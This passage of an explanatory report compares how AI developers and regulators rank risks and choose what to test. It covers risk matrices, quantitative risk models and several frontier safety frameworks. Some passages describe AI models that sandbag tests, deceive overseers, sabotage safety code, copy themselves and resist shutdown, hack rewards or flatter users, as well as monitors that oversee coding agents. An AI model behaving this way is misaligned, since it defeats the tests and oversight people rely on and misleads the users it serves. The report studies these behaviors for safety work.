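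| Expected harm, with h for weapons help ten times lower | Flattery | Agent action | Weapons help | Anywhere from first to last |

Ranking by severity puts weapons help first and flattery last, and ranking by reach reverses that order. The verifiability gate excludes political influence, even though political influence might do as much harm as weapons help. A stricter gate that required the team to measure h as well as p would also exclude weapons help, because ordinary model tests can't show how often dangerous advice leads to an attack. Fact-checkers need such a gate because they have to reach a verdict, but a safety team can restrict or monitor a behavior it can't measure.

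The last row of the table changes only the share of successes that lead to an attack, from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000. The expected harm from weapons help then falls from 1,000 to 100, which moves it from first to last among the three behaviors with known rates. It falls below flattery if h is less than half the original estimate, and below agent action if h is less than a fifth. Running more tests on the model would improve the estimate of p but barely reduce the uncertainty about h. This is one reason why the behavior with the highest expected harm isn't always the most useful one to test.

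Expected harm also doesn't distinguish steady harm from a rare disaster. Flattery would harm about 500 people every year, so the damage might show up in complaints or news reports. The figure for weapons help comes from an attack expected about once in 1,000 years. A team that watched for ten years would have about a 99% chance of seeing no attack, and might wrongly conclude that there was no danger. If the team thinks one disaster with a million victims is worse than a million separate misfortunes, for example because a society might not recover from it, the team should give the disaster a higher severity.

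### Why multiplying scores misleads

When the inputs are this uncertain, a committee might replace the numbers with simple scores. Suppose it scores each behavior from 1 to 5 for severity and from 1 to 5 for how often harm results, where 1 means less than once a month, 3 means about once a week, and 5 means every day. It then multiplies the two scores.

| Behavior | Severity score | Frequency score | Product | Expected harm |
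|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful flattery | 2 | 5 | 10 | 500 |
| Destructive agent action | 3 | 3 | 9 | 200 |
| Weapons help | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1,000 |

Weapons help now comes last, although it has the highest expected harm. In the original figures, a weapons attack is 1,000,000 times as severe as a case of harmful flattery, while harm from flattery is 500,000 times as frequent, so weapons help has twice the expected harm. In the scores, the attack is only 2.5 times as severe and flattery is 5 times as frequent, which puts flattery ahead by a factor of two. The committee scored correctly, but the scale is too narrow to represent differences this large. It gives the same lowest frequency score to something that happens six times a year and something that happens once in 1,000 years.

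The scores are also ordinal, so they show the order of the categories but not the distance between them. A severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but not necessarily twice as bad. In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) observes that people who would never multiply the words "high" and "moderate" will multiply numbers that stand for those words. Adding the scores doesn't solve the problem either, as an expert reviewer of Sehat and colleagues' FABLE framework warned.

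Many organizations put such ratings into a risk matrix, a table of frequency against severity with a priority level in each cell. Cox (2008) analyzed these tables mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate the smaller of two risks higher.

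Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under an American military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, but an ounce counts as a negligible spill, so the first leak gets medium priority and the second gets high priority. Yet the first leak spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

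Cox also found that matrices can lead to worse-than-random decisions when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe hazards tend to be rarer. That is a serious problem for ranking model behaviors, because catastrophic misuse is likely to be much rarer than everyday flattery. Cox showed how a matrix can mislead, but he did not measure how often real teams choose badly because of one. He notes that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions.

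Engineers have had a similar argument about the risk priority number, which is part of failure mode and effects analysis, the method the hospital teams used. A team lists possible failures, scores each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores to get a number from 1 to 1,000. Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, points out that the 1,000 possible combinations of scores produce only 120 different results. A dangerous fault that occurs without warning can get 360, the same as a flaw in a car's fit and finish. Each affects about one car in three, but engineers have a fairly good chance of catching the dangerous fault before production and no chance of catching the cosmetic one.

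A team's disagreement over a single point can also change one failure's priority number much more than another's. Shebl and colleagues compare two failures that both have a priority number of 192. One scores 3 for severity, 8 for likelihood and 8 for detection, and the other scores 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point to severity raises the first number by 64 and the second by 24.

The detection score moves a failure up the engineers' list if they are unlikely to catch it before it reaches a customer, whereas a measurability gate removes a behavior from the list if testers can't measure it. Detecting a fault isn't quite the same as measuring a harm, but a team can likewise treat difficulty in measuring a behavior as a reason to give it more attention.

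AIAG (2019), a car industry body, has since replaced the risk priority number with tables of action priorities in a new handbook. Quality Digest (2020), a trade magazine, illustrates the reason with two failures, one scoring 10, 8 and 3 for severity, likelihood and detection, and the other scoring 3, 8 and 10. Both sets of scores multiply to 240, but the first failure can kill a customer and the second is at worst a minor annoyance. The new tables give most weight to severity, then to likelihood and then to detection. Under the old method, engineers already had to attend to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its risk priority number.

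Wheeler suggests a simpler repair, sorting by severity first and using the other scores only to break ties. In the invented example, this would put weapons help at the top. But because no difference in frequency can make up for one point of severity, it would also put agent action above flattery, which has two and a half times the expected harm.

A team that wants a simple score that preserves proportion can let each point stand for a tenfold increase and add the points, which is equivalent to multiplying the original quantities. Weapons help would get 6 for severity and −3 for frequency, for a total of 3. Flattery would get 0 and 3, also for a total of 3. Its frequency rounds to 3 because 500 cases a year is closer to 1,000 than to 100 on this scale. Agent action would get 0 and 2, for a total of 2. Weapons help and flattery tie, which is a fair summary because nobody knows the figures to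 within a factor of two. Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that similarly uses broad bands for severity and likelihood, each spanning orders of magnitude.

Some engineers who replied to Wheeler's column defended scoring. They said that the point of the exercise is to make a team think carefully about what could fail, and that arguments over the scoring distract from this. Wheeler agreed that going through a list of possible failures before production, when no data are available, can show whether the team has overlooked anything, but he objects to multiplying the scores afterward.

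### How well can anyone estimate the inputs?

Since about 2025, several groups have tried to put numbers into formulas like the one above, mostly for cyberattacks. In the method of Murray and colleagues, experts give a best guess and a plausible range for each input, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies the values, which produces a spread of possible totals instead of a single figure.

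*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It estimates the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. To link these estimates to a model's abilities, the researchers asked how the numbers would change if attackers had an AI that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts made estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other scenarios, the researchers used language models playing the part of experts.

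The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't be higher than 1. The experts simulated by language models came within 6% of the human estimates of probability on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human and simulated experts could differ by more than a factor of ten on how much AI increased the total risk. In two of the nine scenarios, the use of AI at its 2025 level appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates without AI, which lowered the averages. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

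Experts can also share a bias. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that an expert may overestimate the likelihood of a recent, widely reported failure compared with more common risks. Asking more experts won't correct this if they have all read the same news.

The indicators behind the estimates also go out of date quickly. When the cyber models were built around the best AI of autumn 2025, the leading score on Cybench, one of the two benchmarks, was 55%. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected Cybench as an indicator because the best score had reached about 93%, too close to the maximum to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

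Estimates of harm can remain very uncertain even when there is plenty of data, as in Anterola and colleagues' work on cybercrime. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only $16.6 billion. The researchers then calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year, but most of the inputs are their own illustrative assumptions. About 73% of the added harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, and the calculation leaves out any help AI gives defenders. If better defenses prevented half the harm from these common crimes, the $68 billion would fall to about $43 billion.

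They still conclude firmly that public access would cause serious harm, which they define as at least $1 billion a year, adapting a figure that California law applies to single incidents. Their estimate for public access exceeds that threshold even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, which would reduce the estimate from $68 billion to about $14 billion. Their result for access limited to vetted users depends on the exact assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to justify any figure. Nobody, therefore, has a good estimate of the chance that help with a weapon leads to an attack, which is the input that decides the order in the invented example.

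Jackson and colleagues identify two further problems. These risk models can't be checked in the usual way, by comparing predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection.

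Correlated errors can make an estimate of expected harm much less certain. Suppose each of its four inputs could be ten times too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the estimate could be off by a factor of roughly 100. If all four inputs are wrong in the same direction, it could be off by a factor of 10,000. A team that overestimates one input because a danger is getting a lot of attention may well overestimate the others too.

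A team choosing what to test may need only to rank behaviors by expected harm, not to know the totals. Jackson and colleagues note that two risk models can give very different estimates of annual damage and still identify the same countermeasures as most helpful, and they recommend comparing several models for this reason. But a ranking is reliable only where the gaps between behaviors are large compared with the possible error in the estimates. In the invented example, the expected harm from weapons help is only five times that from agent action, so the team can't determine which matters more from estimates that could be wrong by a factor of 100. It could still use those estimates to justify ranking both far ahead of a behavior with an expected harm of 0.001.

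Slow political influence is harder to place, even on this rough scale. Murray, Barrett and colleagues intend their method to cover harmful manipulation, but don't claim it works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects over time. If the influence builds up this way, the team has to judge how much attention it deserves.

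## How do AI developers and regulators choose what to test?

Many AI developers have set out some of their testing priorities in a frontier safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities a company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023. GovAI, a research organization that studies AI governance, reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them.

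The frameworks mostly cover capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe. Developers also test for everyday behaviors such as flattery, but they usually choose these less formally.

### OpenAI's five criteria

The current version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, contains an unusually explicit rule for choosing what to test. OpenAI was still using this version in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach the framework's highest level for hacking ability.

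If the risk from a capability meets five criteria, OpenAI measures that capability in every major release and prepares safeguards for it. The company calls such capabilities tracked categories.

| Criterion | What must be true | What it screens out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can trace a causal path from the capability to a severe harm | Fears that nobody has worked out in detail |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt capability tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Dangers for which no good test exists |
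| Severe | The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Smaller harms |
| Net new | People could not bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI | Harm that was already as easy to do |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it | Slow harm that people could still put right |

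A risk has to meet all five criteria, and three categories currently do: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research, including work on its own successors).

Of the four invented behaviors in the previous section, only help with making a weapon would have a good chance of meeting OpenAI's criteria. Harmful flattery ranked second by expected harm in that example, but it fails on severity because 500 people losing their savings each year is far below OpenAI's threshold. An agent's destructive actions also fail on severity. Slow political influence fails on measurability and probably on the last criterion too.

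OpenAI uses the five criteria only to choose which capabilities get the most formal treatment, with fixed thresholds and a required report before release. It says it set the bar high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that other parts of its safety work deal with lesser harms.

For a risk to meet OpenAI's measurability criterion, a test must track what the model could contribute to a severe harm, but it doesn't have to show how often an attack would follow. If OpenAI required that too, biological weapons would not meet the criterion.

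Whether a capability counts as net new depends heavily on the baseline. Because OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in about 2021, a capability still counts as new even if every rival's model already has it. If the baseline were last year's models, each small improvement could look harmless, and a dangerous capability might never qualify.

### The research list

OpenAI keeps a second list, of research categories, for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet the five criteria. Some need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against a tracked risk. There are five:

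- Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently on a safety test than in real use, for example by hiding a skill.
- Autonomous replication and adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown.
- Undermining safeguards includes deceiving overseers and planting weaknesses in safety code.
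- The nuclear and radiological category covers help with such weapons, much of which OpenAI cannot study outside a classified setting.

For behaviors it can't yet test well, OpenAI promises to work out how they could cause harm, develop better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It also lists ways to respond before good tests exist. For example, if testers suspect sandbagging, they can look for a way to draw out the model's full ability or assume a cautious upper limit for it.

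When OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it moved nuclear risks to the research list and dropped persuasion altogether. It published a paragraph of reasons for each decision but no record of how each candidate risk did on each of the five criteria, so outsiders can't tell how close a rejected risk came to qualifying or what new evidence would bring it back.

### Automated tests for every model, deeper studies for some

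OpenAI also defines capability thresholds for each tracked category. A "High" threshold marks a significant increase in an existing danger, and a "Critical" threshold marks an unprecedented kind of danger. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. Testers therefore need more evidence than a high score on a biology exam, because a novice also needs help with practical laboratory problems.

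OpenAI runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. These tests measure proxies for a dangerous capability, and the company decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed the threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a "deep dive", which might involve expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or an assessment by an outside organization.

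If the automated scores stay below the warning levels, the group may recommend no further action. The quality of the automated tests therefore largely determines which models get the more resource-intensive ones. OpenAI tries to avoid underestimating a model's capabilities by testing a version that rarely refuses and giving it the best available tools. It treats even those results as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the model.

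OpenAI reduces the amount of testing in two further ways. It gives priority to biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole biological and chemical category, because biological weapons could do more damage than chemical ones. It also covers only some models, including new frontier models intended for release and agents that are substantially more capable than earlier ones, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. A smaller model derived from one that was below the High threshold normally needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to think its capabilities have jumped.

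### How the law changes OpenAI's list

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the requirements of California's law on frontier AI and the EU's *Code of Practice*. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* is still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two documents overlap, but the *Frontier Governance Framework* has a much lower threshold for severity. It includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The lower end of the range in the *Preparedness Framework* is about 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for financial losses.

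The legal document has four categories: cyber offense; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It includes nuclear risks and manipulation, which are not tracked categories under OpenAI's own criteria. The listed categories are not necessarily tested equally well. OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for every category except manipulation, where it calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely more on monitoring after release.

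The *Preparedness Framework* will soon change. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it needed a broader approach after a security incident involving Hugging Face and early signs of Astra's hacking ability. It had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. The existing framework mainly measures what a finished model can do, so this is a shift toward testing what models tend to do and testing them earlier.

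### Anthropic's threat models

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in its current version, 3.4, on July 8. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2. The policy has no set of gates like OpenAI's. It names four situations that call for stronger protection:

- A model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.
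- A model could replace the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.
- People rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- AI could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

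The main criterion AI developers and regulators share is severity. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, giving existential threats and the destabilization of global systems as examples, and does not set a minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Other policies and research teams at the company address less severe harms.

Ease of measurement still affects what Anthropic tests. Among the fields where AI could speed up research, Anthropic currently tests models only on AI research. It gives three reasons: the field suits the strengths of current models, it is easier to assess than the others, and faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers sooner. The third reason would justify the choice even if the tests were difficult. But these evaluations could miss a model that became very good at weapons research before it became good at AI research.

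A company can also set a threshold without a benchmark, as Anthropic does for automated research. It will consider the threshold met if either models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Judging this requires evidence from the company's own work and from trends over several generations of models. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed its thresholds, whereas OpenAI sets warning levels for its automated tests beforehand. Anthropic's approach lets the company use better evidence if it becomes available, but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the company has changed its standard.

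Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months, and each report must state the criteria the company used to decide which catastrophic risks to assess. Outsiders can then challenge how the company chose the risks, which they couldn't do from a list alone. The summer 2026 report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also makes an argument about misaligned models that consists of eight claims. One claim is that the company's threat modeling is sufficient, so Anthropic treats the completeness of its list as something it has to defend.

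The August report covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but not cyberattacks. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a blog post, describes these three threat models as a non-exhaustive list. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi called the omission of cyberattacks odd. He understood the argument that cyberattacks alone are not catastrophic enough, but thought that Anthropic needed to deal with them in practice. OpenAI, by contrast, tracks cybersecurity under its own severity threshold. Two companies that both put severity first can therefore differ on whether a risk is central to their frameworks.

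Reach matters more when Anthropic decides which models to examine. Its February 2026 risk report listed the alignment evidence for each group of models the company was running. The company had assessed its main commercial models, but marked some customized models and small, narrow-purpose models "not evaluated". It considered many such groups low-risk regardless of alignment, because the models had limited abilities or few uses. This is a sensible way to save effort as long as someone notices when a little-used model becomes popular.

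Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also uses capability thresholds, called critical capability levels. In September 2025 the company added a level for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework.

### The EU's named risks and the search for others

The EU *Code of Practice* requires developers that sign it to search for risks beyond a fixed list of four. They must always assess the four on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. This applies even when a risk is hard to measure. Developers have to estimate how likely and how severe the harm is, but may do so in words if they have no reliable numbers.

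Signatories must also look for other risks that their model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under the Code, such a risk can be more serious if, for example, the harm grows with the number of users, spreads quickly, sets off further harm or is hard to reverse. OpenAI's five criteria do not explicitly include the number of users. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, in which evaluators look for unexpected behavior without a particular threat in mind.

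How much the search adds depends on the developer, which compiles the candidate risks and makes the first judgment about them. OpenAI's legal framework lists the same four risk categories that the Code names, so OpenAI's search has not added a category to the published list.

The table compares the written rules.

| Scheme | Severity | Reach | Measurability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, tracked categories | Gate, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not a separate criterion | Gate, though a risk that fails may go on the research list |
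| OpenAI, legal framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident | Not a separate criterion | Not a gate, but weaker methods for manipulation |
| Anthropic | Main consideration, with no numerical bar | Affects which models it examines more than which risks | One reason for testing AI research before other fields |
| EU *Code of Practice* | Four risks always included, others judged by their impact | One feature that can make a risk more serious | Not a gate, since signatories may describe a risk in words |

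Fact-checkers consider only claims that can be verified, and they weigh severity when choosing among them. The company frameworks exclude risks below a certain severity, or come close to doing so, which lets a small team concentrate on a few dangers. None of the four schemes ranks risks by multiplying severity, frequency and the chance of harm, although the EU Code and OpenAI's legal framework both call for some estimate of probability and severity.

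### What outside red teams attack

Under a framework, a developer may have to measure hacking ability but still need to decide who should try to break the model and where they should start. According to Ahmad and colleagues' white paper on external red-teaming, OpenAI's staff set the first priorities partly by looking at what went wrong with earlier models and how people are likely to use the new one. They recruit testers suited to those priorities, and the testers can then add to the priorities or change them.

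OpenAI described one such campaign for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme in which companies report on their safety practices. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside red-teamers, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. They had several months to try versions of the model from different stages of training, some with more complete safeguards than others.

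A varied group like this has a better chance of finding a behavior that nobody listed, such as GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices. But with only 100 people for 45 languages, some languages may have had only one or two speakers. OpenAI also recruits people for the problems it expects, so its early guesses affect what they find.

The *Preparedness Framework* gives outsiders a more limited role in testing tracked capabilities. OpenAI brings in independent evaluators if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing and suitable evaluators are available. When it does, OpenAI chooses both which risk to examine and when to examine it.

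Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by early 2025, considers what a system can do and where people will use it, then chooses attacks that could cause real harm in that setting. It might test a model for invented medical details in a tool that summarizes patient records, but test the same model for different problems in a tool that helps people write stories. Testers can take reach into account more easily this way because they know who will use the product, while a developer testing a general-purpose model before release has to guess.

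### How deception and flattery get onto the list

Frameworks mostly list capabilities, but recent system cards also report on propensities, including deception and sycophancy (flattering people or agreeing with them too readily).

Deception has the clearest link to the frameworks, because a deceptive model could undermine the tests for everything else. If a model hides its hacking skill during an evaluation, a low score is weak evidence that it can't hack. OpenAI's definitions of sandbagging and undermining safeguards therefore cover both the ability and the propensity to do so. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer may need evidence that its models lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage users. For this reason, Anthropic has committed to assessing its models' behavior systematically. As part of this, it plans to check its auditing methods with red-teaming and studies of the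 models' internal workings.

OpenAI made sycophancy a standard test only after the problem had reached users. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. It acknowledged that none of its tests before release had specifically tracked this behavior, and it promised to add some that did. The system card for GPT-5, published that August, included results on sycophancy.

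Monitoring can catch some problems before the public sees them. In February 2026, Anthropic described how an AI supervisor checked at least 10% of Claude's code edits and commands for more than 90% of the company's employees. The supervisor flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other AI systems removed common false alarms and summarized the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts, or about one for every 500 flags. The AI systems therefore largely determined which behaviors a person examined closely.

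Anthropic said it was more likely to put a well-staffed team on a major problem it had observed, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers intended. It was less likely to investigate rarer failures that had no clear path to catastrophe. In effect, Anthropic informally ranked behaviors it already knew about by frequency and severity.

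In an August 2026 announcement, OpenAI named reward hacking, deception and unauthorized access as behaviors that become more dangerous as models grow more capable. It had previously focused its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It then extended monitoring to all evaluations and trial-and-error training in which models above a certain capability level use tools. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

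Anthropic is also setting up a regular process for publishing, outside its system cards, what it learns about its models' behavior, and says it will have clear criteria for what it reports and when. These criteria could help outsiders see which observed behaviors the company considers important, but they can cover only what its staff have noticed. Anthropic had not measured how well its follow-up investigations catch misaligned models. It expected them to catch blatant cases but said they might miss subtler ones.

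## What is missed when a risk must be measurable to be tested?

Full Fact can correct a politician who gets waiting list numbers wrong because the British health service publishes them. If a government stops publishing such figures, or publishes figures that nobody trusts, fact-checkers cannot settle a claim like this and have to drop it, even if it is false. A government that hides deaths in its prisons will therefore face fewer corrections on that subject than one that counts them openly, and someone comparing the published fact-checks could conclude that the secretive government was more honest.

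A safety team that tests only measurable behaviors leaves a similar gap. A behavior missing from its results may be harmless, or nobody may know how to measure it. AI developers have more influence over this gap than fact-checkers do, because evidence about a model's behavior often doesn't exist until someone builds a test. If a developer never funds a test, it can truthfully keep saying that no good test exists.

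### How persuasion left OpenAI's list and came back

In the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, OpenAI (2023) tracked four kinds of risk. Three were cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The fourth was persuasion, meaning a model's ability to convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI reasoned that strongly persuasive content is normally rare because it takes a lot of human effort, whereas a model could produce it at almost no cost.

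OpenAI defined four levels of persuasion risk. A "low" model is about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and a "medium" one is about as persuasive as a typical opinion piece from a reputable news source. A "high" model would match a "country-wide change agent", and a "critical" one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated medium or lower with its safeguards in place. The company called the levels speculative and expected to refine them.

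Researchers can test for the medium level by giving some people an article by a model and others one by a journalist, then comparing how much each article changes readers' minds. The high level is much harder to test because nobody can run the same national campaign both with and without the model.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. By then its recent models had reached the medium level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI explained that the framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. It did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed, and its wording suggests the issue was severity more than measurability. The removal therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI dropped a risk because it was hard to measure. OpenAI also said that many of the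 problems needed society-wide solutions, and that it would continue to study persuasion, prohibit political manipulation with its products and investigate misuse.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI thought the update was reasonable, partly because manipulation is difficult to evaluate before release. He also considered manipulation more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. The same skill could presumably draw someone into a conspiracy theory, so a high score for persuasion doesn't show whether a model will do harm.

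Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said the decision ignored context, since persuasion may be especially dangerous to children, people who know little about AI, and people living under authoritarian governments. A test that averages over adult volunteers in a democracy would miss this. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade particular risks just as their models came close to posing them.

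The timing fits Bogen's concern, because under the 2023 rules OpenAI could not have released a model that moved up one more level. But the 2025 revision also let OpenAI release models with high capabilities in the remaining categories if the safeguards were good enough, so it didn't have to drop persuasion to avoid a ban. After dropping it, OpenAI no longer had to measure persuasion for each major release or prepare safeguards against it.

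*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that OpenAI did not even make persuasion a research category. It accepts that society needs to respond to persuasive AI but says this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". The objection is strong because the research list exists partly for capabilities that OpenAI can't yet measure rigorously. If measurement had been the only obstacle, persuasion would have belonged on that list. Leaving it off suggests that OpenAI doubted persuasion could contribute to harm on the required scale, or preferred to deal with it elsewhere.

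OpenAI brought persuasion back in 2026 as "harmful manipulation", in the governance framework it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules. The new category includes influence operations and election interference. The framework defines three tiers of risk for each of its other three categories but none for manipulation, and OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory. The company argues that monitoring after release and other system-wide measures may suit this risk better than testing a model beforehand.

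For influence operations, this is a good argument. Once a model is in use, a company may notice hundreds of accounts asking for versions of the same political message, which no earlier test could have revealed. Monitoring is less useful against the slow political influence in the invented example, because no malicious account is involved and each slightly slanted answer looks ordinary. Monitoring also begins only after people start using the model, and a developer can't monitor a model that people download and run on their own computers.

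### Nuclear weapons and secret evidence

In the same 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its tracked categories to its research list, and this time it cited the difficulty of studying them. Making a working nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge, as well as fissile material and specialized equipment, so OpenAI says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

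OpenAI does test whether its models refuse to help people build such weapons. A refusal test measures how well the safeguards work, but not how much the model could help someone who got past them. The 2026 governance framework puts nuclear, biological and chemical threats in one category, but the only threats named in its two higher tiers are biological and chemical. A reader could easily assume that a result for the whole category covers nuclear weapons too.

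The evidence needed to test for this risk exists, but somebody else holds it. Better test design won't solve this problem, and OpenAI plans to work with national security officials on how to assess the risk. Persuasion is different because no government agency holds the missing evidence.

### When an easy test stands in for the harm

A team can also satisfy a measurability requirement through proxy substitution, which means picking a test that is easy to run and treating the result as a measure of the harm. Testers can't avoid proxies entirely, because they shouldn't let people make a weapon to find out whether a model helps them do it. OpenAI openly describes its automated tests as proxies. But several steps may separate a proxy from the harm, and a model that does well at the first step may be of little help with the rest.

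Two studies of AI and biology show how much can change over one such step. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices written and computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons. Some could use only the internet, and others could also use AI models. Results from experts who had the internet but no AI were available for four of the eight sets of problems, and the novices with AI did better than these experts on three of those four. Zhang and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which a leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems in writing.

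Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, made the comparison in a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. The AI models came from the same three companies and the same period as the other study's main models, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests.

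| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Written and computer-based problems | Practical laboratory work |
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Estimated effect of AI, with 95% interval | 4.16 times the accuracy (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 times the success rate on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

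In the main laboratory test, only 4 of the 77 people with AI and 5 of the 76 without it succeeded, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The two effects in the last row are not directly comparable because they measure different things. Still, a team that used the first to predict the second would have expected AI to multiply the success rate by about four, while Hong and colleagues estimated about 1.4.

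The laboratory trial also showed some of the likely reasons. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

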